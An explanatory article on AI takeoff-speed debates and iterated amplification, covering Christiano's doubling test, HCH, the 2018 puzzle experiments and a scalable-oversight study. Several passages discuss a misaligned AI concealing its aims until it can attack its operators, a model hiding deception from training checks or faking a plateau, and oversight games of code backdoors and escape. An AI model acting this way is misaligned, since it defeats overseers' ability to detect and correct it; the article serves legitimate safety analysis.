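# Takeoff speed and whether amplification yields gradual capability growth

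## What amplification and takeoff mean

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence (AI), in which a model learns to reproduce the answers of a slower, stronger system built from many copies of itself. Its designers hope that repeating this step will make models more capable than the people who train them. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who proposed iterated amplification, is also the leading defender of the view that takeoff will be gradual. His main opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects it to be sudden.

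If AI passes human level through an amplification loop in which each model is only a little better than the last, takeoff may be gradual and people may have time to react. Whether this follows depends largely on what "gradual" means.

### Iterated amplification

Suppose a planner has to design a city's bus network, a job too big for one person to do well or even check. She splits it among twenty assistants. One counts passengers at the hospital, another works out how many drivers the budget will cover, and another looks for streets too narrow for a bus. She combines their answers into a plan better than any of them would have drawn up alone, but it takes the whole office a week. An apprentice then studies thousands of the office's questions and answers until he can give much the same answers in a minute. The planner replaces her assistants with copies of the apprentice, the new office takes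 on harder work, and its answers are used to train a second apprentice. In iterated amplification, the apprentices are AI models. Amplification is combining weaker workers into a slow but more capable office, and distillation is training a fast apprentice on the office's answers. One round of both is a cycle, and the overseer is whoever supplies the answers the next model learns from.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed the method for tasks where nobody can write down a score for success and no single person can judge the result. A human stays involved because the goal is defined only by how that person splits up questions and combines the answers. At each point in training, they wrote, the amplified system is "modestly smarter" than the model on its own, and the model learns to catch up with it. If all goes well,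 the final model behaves roughly like an exponentially large team of copies of the human. The method matters to the argument about takeoff because it describes an AI that becomes much more capable through a series of modest improvements.

### When takeoff starts and ends

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the period between the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, and the arrival of superintelligence. Both points are hard to identify precisely. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in the physical world. She considers how quickly batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft would improve if AI took over all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields.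 Her measure is the number of years of progress the fields would then make in each calendar year, where a year of progress is the average annual improvement over the past twenty years.

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, dates the start of takeoff much earlier, to when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. It dates the end to when AI could do all of them. An AI that can do every cognitive task is close to what most people mean by AGI, so Davidson's takeoff ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Two people using these different definitions could agree on the date of every event and still disagree about how long takeoff lasted.

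### Speed and continuity

The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, lists speed and continuity as separate features of a takeoff. Speed is how much AI improves in a given time, and continuity is whether it improves smoothly or in jumps. People often use "slow", "soft", "gradual" and "continuous" interchangeably.

*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) defines a continuous takeoff as one that roughly matches what people would have expected by extrapolating past progress, with no single project getting far ahead of the others. Its example is generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators that went from poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 to nearly photographic ones by late 2018. Each paper improved a little on the one before and used more computing power.

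Much steeper curves are possible without a jump. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper argue that once a laboratory has AI that can fully replace its staff, it can multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and that if those AIs do AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. A technology could also advance slowly overall but in large jumps, with decades of stagnation in between.

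Whether a process looks continuous also depends on what one measures. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year but that people can measure only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal about better benchmark scores. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, though the rate of improvement is the same. Yudkowsky made a similar point in an online exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), writing that an almost-critical nuclear reactor did exist before the first critical one, but only an hour before. A claim that progress will be continuous therefore means little unless it specifies the quantity, and smooth growth in a model's ability does not guarantee smooth growth in its effects.

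If takeoff is continuous, each system is only slightly better than the last, so people can find and correct a fault in a weak system before a strong one has it, and they can use existing AIs to monitor newer ones. Speed determines how long they have to do this. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* treats clock time as less important than continuity, on the ground that the real danger is a project that breaks away from the trend. This seems to underrate speed, because it is hard to learn much from a system that appears only a week before its successor, however small the difference between them.

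### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" (February 2018) defines "slow takeoff" in a way that can be checked against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output, the value of all goods and services the world produces, doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval has to come first because any one-year doubling also falls within a four-year interval in which output at least doubled. Without that condition, almost any takeoff would count as slow.

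World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. If growth runs at 12, 20, 20 and 25 percent in successive years, output doubles in four years, and the takeoff is slow if growth later reaches 100 percent. If growth instead stays at 3 percent for three years, then rises to 30 percent in the fourth and 300 percent in the fifth, the takeoff is fast, because output grew by only about 42 percent over the first four years. Yet in this second case growth rose tenfold in each of the last two years. A takeoff can therefore fail the test without any break in the trend of its final years, so the test is a better guide to speed than to continuity.

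Christiano expects AI powerful enough for annual growth of, say, 50 percent before there is AI powerful enough to double output in a year. He thinks the gap between the two is likely to be years rather than months or decades. He is not very confident in this forecast, and has put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at about 30 percent and the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky describes at 10 to 20 percent. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave similar odds in 2022, with a 69 percent chance of a slow takeoff, Astral Codex Ten reported.

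Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast. A world economy that doubles in four years is growing more than six times as fast as today's, and he has compared the process to an Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster. He argued in the essay that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems transform the world before the strongest ones exist. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He objected that it holds fixed the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable, while people who expect a slow takeoff usually put that date later, and so themselves expect AI's great effects to come later.

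Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post draws the same contrast with more recent forecasts. On the "fast" view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and then takes only months or even days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the "slow" view, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but the feedback requires machines to take over physical work as well, such as making the chips. That takes longer and leaves visible traces along the way, though the world still goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within a few years. Most sceptics instead expect AI to make research modestly faster or merely keep it from slowing down, which would be called slow in ordinary speech but which Cotra describes as no takeoff at all.

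### The objection to measuring output

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, accepts that Christiano's test is clear but thinks it measures the wrong thing. He argues that people should care about the point of no return, when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risks from AI. Output grows only after firms have spread a technology through the economy, which can take years. An AI system that set out to take control would only need to neutralise its opposition, which might take much less time. The point of no return could therefore come before growth accelerates.

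Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, while world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850, so someone watching only output would have noticed the change in power a century and a half late. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison, and he allows that the point of no return might also come years after growth takes off. He concludes that the point of no return and the rise in growth are only loosely connected. He would judge a takeoff by the period leading up to the point of no return: whether minor disasters give warning, how aware people are of the danger, how many rival projects there are and how much their systems differ, and how strange the world has already become.

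Christiano replied that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms can deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one exists. The disagreement comes down to whether an AI can spread through the economy before its developers build a better one. Kokotajlo expects the better one to come first, and he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 70 percent. Christiano gave a slow takeoff about the same chance.

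Yudkowsky goes further, telling Christiano that he expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until the world abruptly ends, because regulation and bureaucracy will keep most of AI's benefits out of the statistics. He pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when design is no longer the bottleneck. The doubling test can settle a bet about the economy, but it cannot show how much capability a model gained from a single cycle of amplification and distillation, because output responds only when people put the model to use.

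### How the debate developed

The argument began in late 2008 as a series of blog posts between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected them. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly. As Hanson summarised the claim, a single computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world. He doubted this, and pointed to the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built tools in order to build better tools and gave the first public demonstration of the mouse. The team never came close to dominating anything, Hanson argued, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community.

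Yudkowsky answered that once an AI puts much of its effort into improving itself, its progress should be either flat or explosive. He also ruled out some outcomes, including one in which programmers push an AI that hardly modifies itself up to human level, then to the level of a very smart person, then somewhat beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly. Successful iterated amplification would look much like this from outside. Christiano began describing the method in blog posts around 2016, and the paper with Shlegeris and Amodei followed in 2018, the same year as "Takeoff Speeds".

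In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on that essay, and he and Christiano then debated it. They struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, since both expected fairly steady progress in the near term. Months later they settled on a bet about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky thought an early win somewhat more likely than Christiano did. In the summer of 2025 models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. The medals are therefore weak evidence about whether progress jumps.

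### Step size, pace and duration

Suppose that each cycle of amplification and distillation raises a model's score on some agreed scale by 5 percent. With one cycle a year, the score doubles in a little over fourteen years. With one cycle a week, it doubles in a little over fourteen weeks and is more than twelve times higher after a year. If each gain is only half the one before (5 percent, then 2.5, then 1.25), the score levels off about 10 percent above its starting point, however quickly the cycles follow one another. All three loops begin with the same 5 percent gain, but the first leads to slow growth, the second to explosive growth and the third to a plateau. Nobody has such a scale for general ability, and real gains would be less regular, but the course of a real loop would also depend on how large each step is, how quickly the next one follows, and whether the gains continue or level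 off.

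## How one cycle of amplification and distillation works

In the usual notation for iterated amplification, H is the person who splits up the questions and combines the answers, and A[0] is the first AI model. Amplify(H, A[0]) stands for H working with many copies of A[0]. Distillation turns this system into a new model, A[1], whose copies then help H to train A[2]. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, condenses the procedure into one line:

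A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

The number in brackets counts the cycles. H stays the same throughout, and only the assistants change.

### Starting from an untrained model

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the usual introduction to the method, uses a personal assistant as its example. Cotra assumes that A[0] can already do this job almost as well as H. This assumption makes the method easy to picture, but readers of the post objected that it is misleading. Her own outline of the algorithm instead starts from a randomly initialized model, whose answers are gibberish.

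The process can start with a useless model because H can ignore it. In the first cycle, the amplified system is H working alone, and A[1] learns to copy the easiest things H can do. H can then delegate those tasks to A[1] and attempt something slightly harder.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the nonprofit Ought, gives an example in which each worker has fifteen minutes. The first worker has to multiply 351 by 5,019. She asks two other workers for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, and they reply with 1,505,700 and 250,950. She then asks another worker to add those two numbers to 5,019, and reports the total, 1,761,669. In iterated amplification, copies of the model take the place of the other workers. After training on enough of these answers, the next model should be able to give 1,761,669 directly, so a multiplication of this size can serve as one small question within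 a larger problem.

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) describes the same climb more formally. It sorts tasks into levels of difficulty, T0, T1, T2 and so on. People supply answers only for T0, the easiest level, but they also demonstrate how to split a task at any higher level into several tasks at the level below. Amplification solves tasks at level Tn by splitting them into tasks the model can already do, and distillation then trains the model to solve Tn tasks in a single call. The model would climb one level per cycle indefinitely if training worked perfectly and people could always find a suitable split, but neither is safe to assume.

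### How the model can come to exceed H

A model that only imitates a person's finished work will not get far beyond that person. In iterated amplification, H only has to judge how to divide a hard problem and how to combine the pieces, both of which are easier than demonstrating a full solution. For example, someone who knows the times tables and can add could direct the multiplication of two 100-digit numbers without being able to remember either one. Limits of time and memory apply to each contribution separately, so the total can be much larger than any one person could manage.

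The team does not have to be efficient either. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together do even 10 percent better than one, the next model has something to learn. A firm that hired ten people to get 10 percent better work would soon go bankrupt, but in the loop the extra labour is used for training, and afterwards a single copy can produce work of roughly the improved quality. The copies can also work one after another, so tasks that are hard to do in parallel may still benefit, and H does not have to manage their careers or office politics.

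The AI is unlikely to improve evenly, because a neural network does not learn every skill equally well. An early model would probably be far better than H at some tasks and far worse at others, so there may be no single cycle in which the AI passes human level. For example, it could exceed human ability in arithmetic many cycles before it could handle a delicate conversation.

### The limit: humans consulting HCH

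If distillation lost nothing and the loop ran forever, the result would approach an idealised system that Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016) describes a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

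If every Hugh passed his question on unchanged, the chain would go on forever and nobody would do any work. A reader of the post suggested avoiding this by having Hugh answer any question he can and break any other into smaller ones. Asked to prove a theorem, he might see that he could prove it from three simpler results, and ask for a proof of each. The copy working on one of these might ask for three even simpler results. Eventually some copy gets a question so easy that he writes down the proof, and the answers go back up the chain. No copy needs to see more than his own question and the replies to the questions he asks.

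Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) explains why the loop heads in this direction. Training a model to match its own amplified version pushes it towards HCH, the fixed point at which amplification no longer changes its answers. Reaching HCH would take an infinite amount of data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. A real loop would stop short of it, and the definition of HCH doesn't specify how far short or how many cycles it would take to come close.

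There may also be more than one fixed point. Another reader imagined a reply so persuasive that any Hugh who received it would pass on the same reply. That reply would appear at every level and satisfy the definition of HCH, even though it answered nothing. Christiano agreed that the definition allows several solutions unless the chain of questions eventually ends, and that ruling out the bad ones would take separate work.

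### Labour and skill

The imitated team grows quickly with each cycle. Suppose H splits every question into ten. A[1] has learned only from H, so it stands in for one person. A[2] has learned from H working with ten copies of A[1], so it stands in for 11 people. A[3] stands in for H and ten teams of 11, which makes 111 people, and A[4] stands in for H and ten teams of 111. A[4]'s team is a tree with three levels below H and 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 calls to a human-like worker. Each further cycle adds about one level and multiplies the simulated labour by about ten. With b subquestions per question, the model after n cycles stands in for (bⁿ − 1)/(b − 1) people.

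Although the team grows with each cycle, H still consults only ten assistants to produce each training answer. To produce an answer for A[5] to learn from, H consults ten copies of A[4], just as H consulted ten copies of A[3] in the cycle before. Without distillation, running the whole tree would take 11,111 workers. Evans and colleagues note that the number of calls in a full tree can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, which soon makes the tree impossible to run. Distillation keeps the growing team practical to run, provided that a model of manageable size can learn to imitate it.

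A team of 11,111 is ten times as large as a team of 1,111, but we wouldn't expect its answers to be ten times as good. Suppose each tenfold increase in labour adds five points to the score on some test of skill. The score then rises by five points per cycle, while the simulated workforce grows tenfold. Progress looks gradual when measured by the test score and explosive when measured by the number of workers. The better measure depends on the job. The number of workers matters a great deal for checking a million lines of code for errors, because the job divides into nearly independent parts, but it matters much less for a problem that depends on one difficult idea.

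A reader once asked Christiano to estimate what a tree of people could do if it had ten levels, ten questions per person and one day for each person to think. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that, with a suitable person, this was roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could also pass on references to material they had not read themselves. He said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. On that view, three million years of labour in one-day pieces might achieve less than a single student does in a few years. Neither had measured how quickly labour turns into skill, so we cannot calculate from the size of the tree how much more capable each cycle makes the model.

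### Gains and losses in a cycle

In one cycle, amplification adds an amount a to the current model's ability X, and distillation loses an amount d. The amplified system has ability X + a, and the next model has ability X + a − d. If X is 100, a is 10 and d is 4, the next model has ability 106, and another cycle with the same gain and loss brings it to 112. The model improves as long as a is larger than d. If they are equal, its ability stays the same, however large a is.

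As the model improves, the gain can shrink because a team of copies adds almost nothing to what the model can already do, and the loss can grow because the team's work becomes too complicated for one model to absorb. Evans and colleagues give the example of a small neural network, which cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single call even when it trains on correct answers. They add that a single call cannot, in general, replace an exponentially large tree of calls. A loop could therefore make steady progress for several cycles and then stall, although a larger model might restart progress.

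Errors add to the loss. Suppose a model answers 99 percent of subquestions correctly, and H needs ten correct replies to get the whole answer right. If the errors are independent, the amplified system succeeds about 90 percent of the time. If the next model copies this system exactly, and H again needs ten correct replies, success falls to about 37 percent. Ought raises the same problem and concludes that a scheme has to amplify reliability along with capability. One remedy is to put each subquestion to three copies of the model and take the majority answer. With independent errors, this cuts the error rate from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent but takes three times as much computation. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

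Christiano and colleagues stress that during distillation the model may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole, which can be much more efficient than solving the pieces separately, as the team does. Hubinger thinks a model might compress the team's methods so well that it becomes stronger than the system it imitates. In that case d would be negative, and the step would be larger than the improvement from amplification alone. The size of a step therefore depends partly on how the network learns.

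### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles with exact answers. A short computer program that could split each puzzle into parts took the place of H, and the model had to learn to solve the whole puzzle.

| Puzzle | What the model has to work out | Consultations of H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after as many as 63 repetitions of the same shuffle | 7,000 |
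| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains a given point | 20,000 |

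The first puzzle is like following one card through a pack of 64 while somebody repeats an identical shuffle. To find where the card in position 5 will be after 32 shuffles, H asks where it will be after 16. If the reply is position 23, H asks where a card in position 23 will be after another 16, which gives the answer to the original question. H can work out two or three shuffles without the model by looking up the effect of a single shuffle. Once the model has learned those, H can use it to answer questions about four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. Each new level of the tree roughly doubles the number of shuffles the model can handle, so progress again looks steady when measured in levels but exponential when measured in shuffles.

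Four processes ran at the same time. The first used H and copies of the model to answer questions, and recorded every choice H made. The second trained another model to predict those choices, so that H would be needed less often. The third used that model in place of H to answer many more questions, and the fourth trained the main model on the answers. The team compared the result with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model of the same kind trains directly on correct answers.

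The amplified version learned all five puzzles, with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed about twice as much computation per question because the system had to produce its own training answers, but running a second machine in parallel kept the total time the same. Amplification needed only the thousands of consultations listed in the table, which gave guidance on how to split a problem, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples.

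In measurements on the shuffling puzzle, the amplified system was more accurate at every level of difficulty than the model, which was still learning to imitate it. But the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than the model was at the level below, because it needed several correct replies to get one answer right. In these experiments, the errors stayed small enough for the model to keep advancing.

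The experiments are much weaker evidence about open-ended work. All five puzzles have simple, known rules for splitting them up, and the team acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can do the same for real tasks. The training questions also have to include the kinds of subquestion that H will ask. The team could arrange this in advance for puzzles, but it would be harder for something like economic policy. Evans and colleagues point out that the team trained a fresh model for each puzzle, so no model had to master several kinds of problem. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as in its "very early stages" and said the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to surpass it. The experiments showed that a model can start from random answers and improve by learning from copies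 of itself working together, but they did not test whether such a model could go beyond the best human work.

Researchers have since tried related loops with language models. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) trained a small model on records of a larger model calling models on parts of its input. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) trained later models on earlier models' solutions to simple planning problems.

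### Why cycles are not separate generations

The 2018 system trained one model continuously, although the labels A[1], A[2] and A[3] suggest a series of models, each finished before work on the next begins. The model learned from the amplified system while the amplified system used copies of the model, so an improvement in one soon improved the other. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the model "chases this moving target". The copies also changed smoothly, because they ran on an average of the model's recent settings, taken over about a thousand small training updates.

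Christiano has since commented that iteration should happen in parallel with ordinary training and so take exactly as long as training does. On this account, cycles add no separate delay, so adding up their durations would not show how long takeoff will last. A three-month training run might deepen the imitated tree by two levels or by ten.

It also means that developers can make the steps almost as small as they like by updating the assistants more often, without slowing the growth in ability. If the developers released only the finished model and none of the intermediate versions, the public would experience the whole training run as a single step.

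Small steps help with safety only if somebody examines the model along the way. In one scheme Hubinger analyses, each time the developers update the version of the model that serves as H's assistant, H and the assistant inspect the model in training for deception and other dangerous behaviour. Hubinger warns that these checks must be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, because a deceptive model might then start to hide its deception.

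## The argument that small steps make progress gradual

The conclusion that an amplification loop would carry AI past human level gradually rests on five premises:

1. Amplification adds a modest gain. A team of copies does somewhat better than one copy, but not vastly better.
2. The trained model does not overshoot its overseer. It ends up at most as capable as the team it learned from.
3. The chain has no gaps. Each model learns from an amplified version of the model just before it, and developers never skip ahead.
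4. Each cycle takes a substantial amount of time.
5. No other way of building AI gets far ahead of the loop.

A modest gain and no overshoot together limit the size of a single step. If the chain also has no gaps, the limit applies to every step, and progress is continuous. The speed of progress also depends on how long each cycle takes. The premise about other methods extends the conclusion from one training loop to AI development as a whole, because takeoff depends on the most capable systems anyone builds. None of the premises requires the gains to continue, so a loop that stalled far below human level could satisfy them all.

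### How fast small steps can add up

Fifty steps of 5 percent multiply a model's ability by about 11.5, because each gain builds on the last. This takes a little over four years at one step a month, but less than two months at one step a day. With steps of only 0.1 percent, the same increase takes about 2,440 steps, but at one step a minute, they would take under two days.

In general, if no step raises ability by more than a fraction g, and no cycle takes less than τ years, then ability can grow in one year by at most a factor of

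(1 + g)^(1/τ)

If each cycle improves capability by at most 5 percent, monthly cycles limit growth to about 80 percent a year. With daily cycles, the limit is a factor of about 54 million a year, which is too high to be useful. The claim that progress will be slow therefore depends heavily on the length of a cycle, which is hard to determine. Christiano expects the loop to run inside ordinary training, where a cycle has no fixed length, and AI systems that speed up research could shorten training.

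Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes that AI capabilities will grow in small steps, but not that they will grow slowly. Under this assumption, which it calls approximate continuity, general capabilities will not jump as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. The plan sets no limit on progress per calendar year, because AI that automates research could make those inputs grow very quickly. Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote the plan, agreed in an interview with Filan (2025), *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, that capabilities could therefore rise smoothly with research effort and still rise rapidly in calendar time.

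This kind of continuity lets developers prepare for the capabilities likely to appear over the next few increases in scale, and leave much stronger ones for later. But it doesn't guarantee them enough time. Shah and colleagues expect that if progress accelerated rapidly, people would have very little time to notice and fix problems, and AI might have to take over more of the safety work.

### Where a step could be large

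The premise that a model never overshoots its overseer may be false. Hubinger thinks a model could become stronger than the team it imitates by compressing the team's methods, and adds that a developer needs this compression to make training affordable. Compression need not cause overshooting, since a model can use less compute without doing the work any better. Even so, the premises are in tension. Limiting compression keeps each model safely below its overseer but may make training too expensive for the developer to keep up with rivals. Compressing enough to keep up could make the steps larger than the gain from amplification.

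The chain could also begin with a large gap. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a Go program that beat the nineteenth-century master Shusaku would be easier than building one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that could imitate a human perfectly would have to be superintelligent, because it would need all of that person's abilities in addition to its own. If the loop needed perfect imitation, developers would have to build a superintelligence before completing the first cycle.

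Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible and does not rely on it. He wants to train imitations that make plenty of mistakes but never work towards a harmful goal, and to use amplification to make up for their lack of skill. Yudkowsky's objection then shifts to safety. He would trust an imitation that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, but not one that people simply could not tell apart from a human, because it could still do harm in ways that people cannot detect.

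The evidence on capability favours Christiano. In the 2018 puzzle experiments, the models started from random answers and improved without perfectly imitating anyone. The experiments did not test Yudkowsky's safety objection, because a model solving these puzzles has no opportunity to pursue a harmful goal.

### The slightly worse AI

Christiano also has an argument for gradual progress that does not depend on amplification. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the smarter AI would. As Astral Codex Ten puts it, whenever people can build something cool, they could probably have built a slightly less cool version a little earlier, and it would still have been pretty cool.

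The reason to expect the weaker version is that less capable AI would already be very profitable. Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues in "Takeoff Speeds" that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits. Developers compete to make AI useful, so they are unlikely to pass up such large profits until a single project makes the whole leap.

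In his 2021 commentary, which opens his published exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepts that there will be a precursor of some kind, but denies that having 95 percent of the technology means having even 10 percent of the impact. He asks which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also knows of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but not ones that flew 80 percent slower. His favourite example is the chimpanzee, which has most of the human brain's machinery but almost none of the human effect on the world.

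The Amazon example is weak because a slightly worse shop may fail because Amazon exists, while Christiano's argument is about the time before the better product arrives. Bitcoin is a better example because Yudkowsky asks about the year before it appeared, but few people were then trying to get rich by inventing digital money. Christiano's argument applies to fields where many well-funded teams are already competing to build the most useful product, as they now are in AI.

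Yudkowsky also argues that a small difference in ability can completely change what an AI does. An AI that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95 percent of the meaning of its actions would do nothing, because it would get caught. A slightly better AI that can hide everything would act. The weaker AI might come only five days before the better one, as with his almost-critical reactor.

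Yudkowsky says Christiano's argument requires three separate things to change smoothly: the technology, the thinking it produces, and the effect of that thinking on the world. He concedes that if all three did, a more primitive version of a world-conquering technology should make somebody a lot of money. He can imagine a company selling superhuman translation for six months before the world ends, but he does not think this would double world output or save anyone.

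An amplification loop that worked as intended would answer part of this objection. By assumption, the forty-ninth model has almost the same ability as the fiftieth, not just most of the same ideas. This addresses the link between technology and thinking but not the link between thinking and impact, which is where the example of the AI that hides its actions applies. The forty-ninth model could behave perfectly because it expected to be caught, and the fiftieth could attack its operators, even though the two scored nearly the same on every test of ability.

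### Does amplification produce gradual growth or depend on it?

A developer might still catch the forty-ninth model by testing how well it can deceive, instead of waiting to see whether it does. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on why AI safety researchers disagree, describes a version of this in which developers test the model throughout training on tasks that call for deception. If ability grows smoothly, the model should deceive clumsily before it deceives well, and the clumsy attempts give the developers a warning and something to study. The oversight in iterated amplification could serve the same purpose on a larger scale.

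In the discussion below the essay, its author writes that iterated amplification makes much more sense in a world where capability grows continuously. A working loop that came to a steep part of the curve should slow down and warn its operators. If the curve had a true break, the operators would step off the cliff at some unknown point. On this account, the method needs gradual growth to work.

Amplification helps keep the steps small by giving each new model a target only modestly beyond its predecessor. But the target only partly determines the model's ability. A modest target would not limit a network that suddenly acquired a powerful general skill while learning to match it. Developers might also switch to a much larger network, or to a new design that learned far more from the same answers. Whether ability responds smoothly to such changes is a question about machine learning in general.

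Christiano starts from the same premise in his own defence, a comment under Yudkowsky's critique. He wrote that developers can use a system nearly as smart as the AI in training to guide that training. He expects a superintelligent AI to come before an extremely superintelligent one, and a pretty intelligent AI before that. Amplification can make the overseer smarter than the trainee. But "even if we can't get amplification to work", he thinks the large gap that Yudkowsky imagines between them is unreasonable, because the overseer would be only a little less smart than the trainee.

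So Christiano already expects small gaps between successive AIs, and amplification is meant to turn them into a safety advantage. Citing amplification as strong evidence that the gaps will be small would therefore be circular. A successful loop would give some evidence, since it would show that at least one route to greater ability has no large jumps, but other routes might still have them.

The essay's readers also questioned whether continuity helps if progress is fast. One imagined a new learning algorithm that went from random behaviour to the level of a preschool child in its first 24 hours of training, and to superintelligence in the next 24. Its progress would be continuous, but the developers would gain almost nothing from that. The author replied that the developers could still choose to stop at roughly human level if they had fast, automatic oversight. Another reader pointed out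 that a misaligned AI might fake a plateau at about human level until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

The first reader thought that even a year or two would make little difference, because the safety problems would be hard and competition would rule out a pause. The author was more hopeful that a small disaster or widespread alarm would persuade people to stop. This part of the disagreement is more about institutions than learning curves. Gradual progress within a single training run can help a developer who has an automatic brake and is willing to use it, but even two years of gradual progress may not help a developer who is under too much competitive pressure to pause.

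### How close an overseer needs to be

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on a chain in which each AI oversees a stronger one. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which is the overseer, and a Houdini, a usually stronger AI that tries to get past it. Each model has an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players use, for its skill in each role. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

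1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50 percent chance, and a Houdini 400 points ahead leaves it with about 9 percent.

The team distinguished a model's skill at a game from its general ability, which they measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They proposed that skill stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again once the model plays perfectly. They tested this on a game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever says "21" wins. Models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' results roughly followed the expected curve.

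The team then had language models play four games closer to real oversight. In Mafia, one hidden killer tries to outlast five villagers. In Debate, two models argue opposite answers and a weaker model judges. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard reviews it. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company while the Guard monitors it. The team used the results to calculate how likely a chain of overseers, with the best number of steps, would be to control a model 400 points of general ability above the first overseer.

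| Game | Role whose skill rises faster with general ability | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

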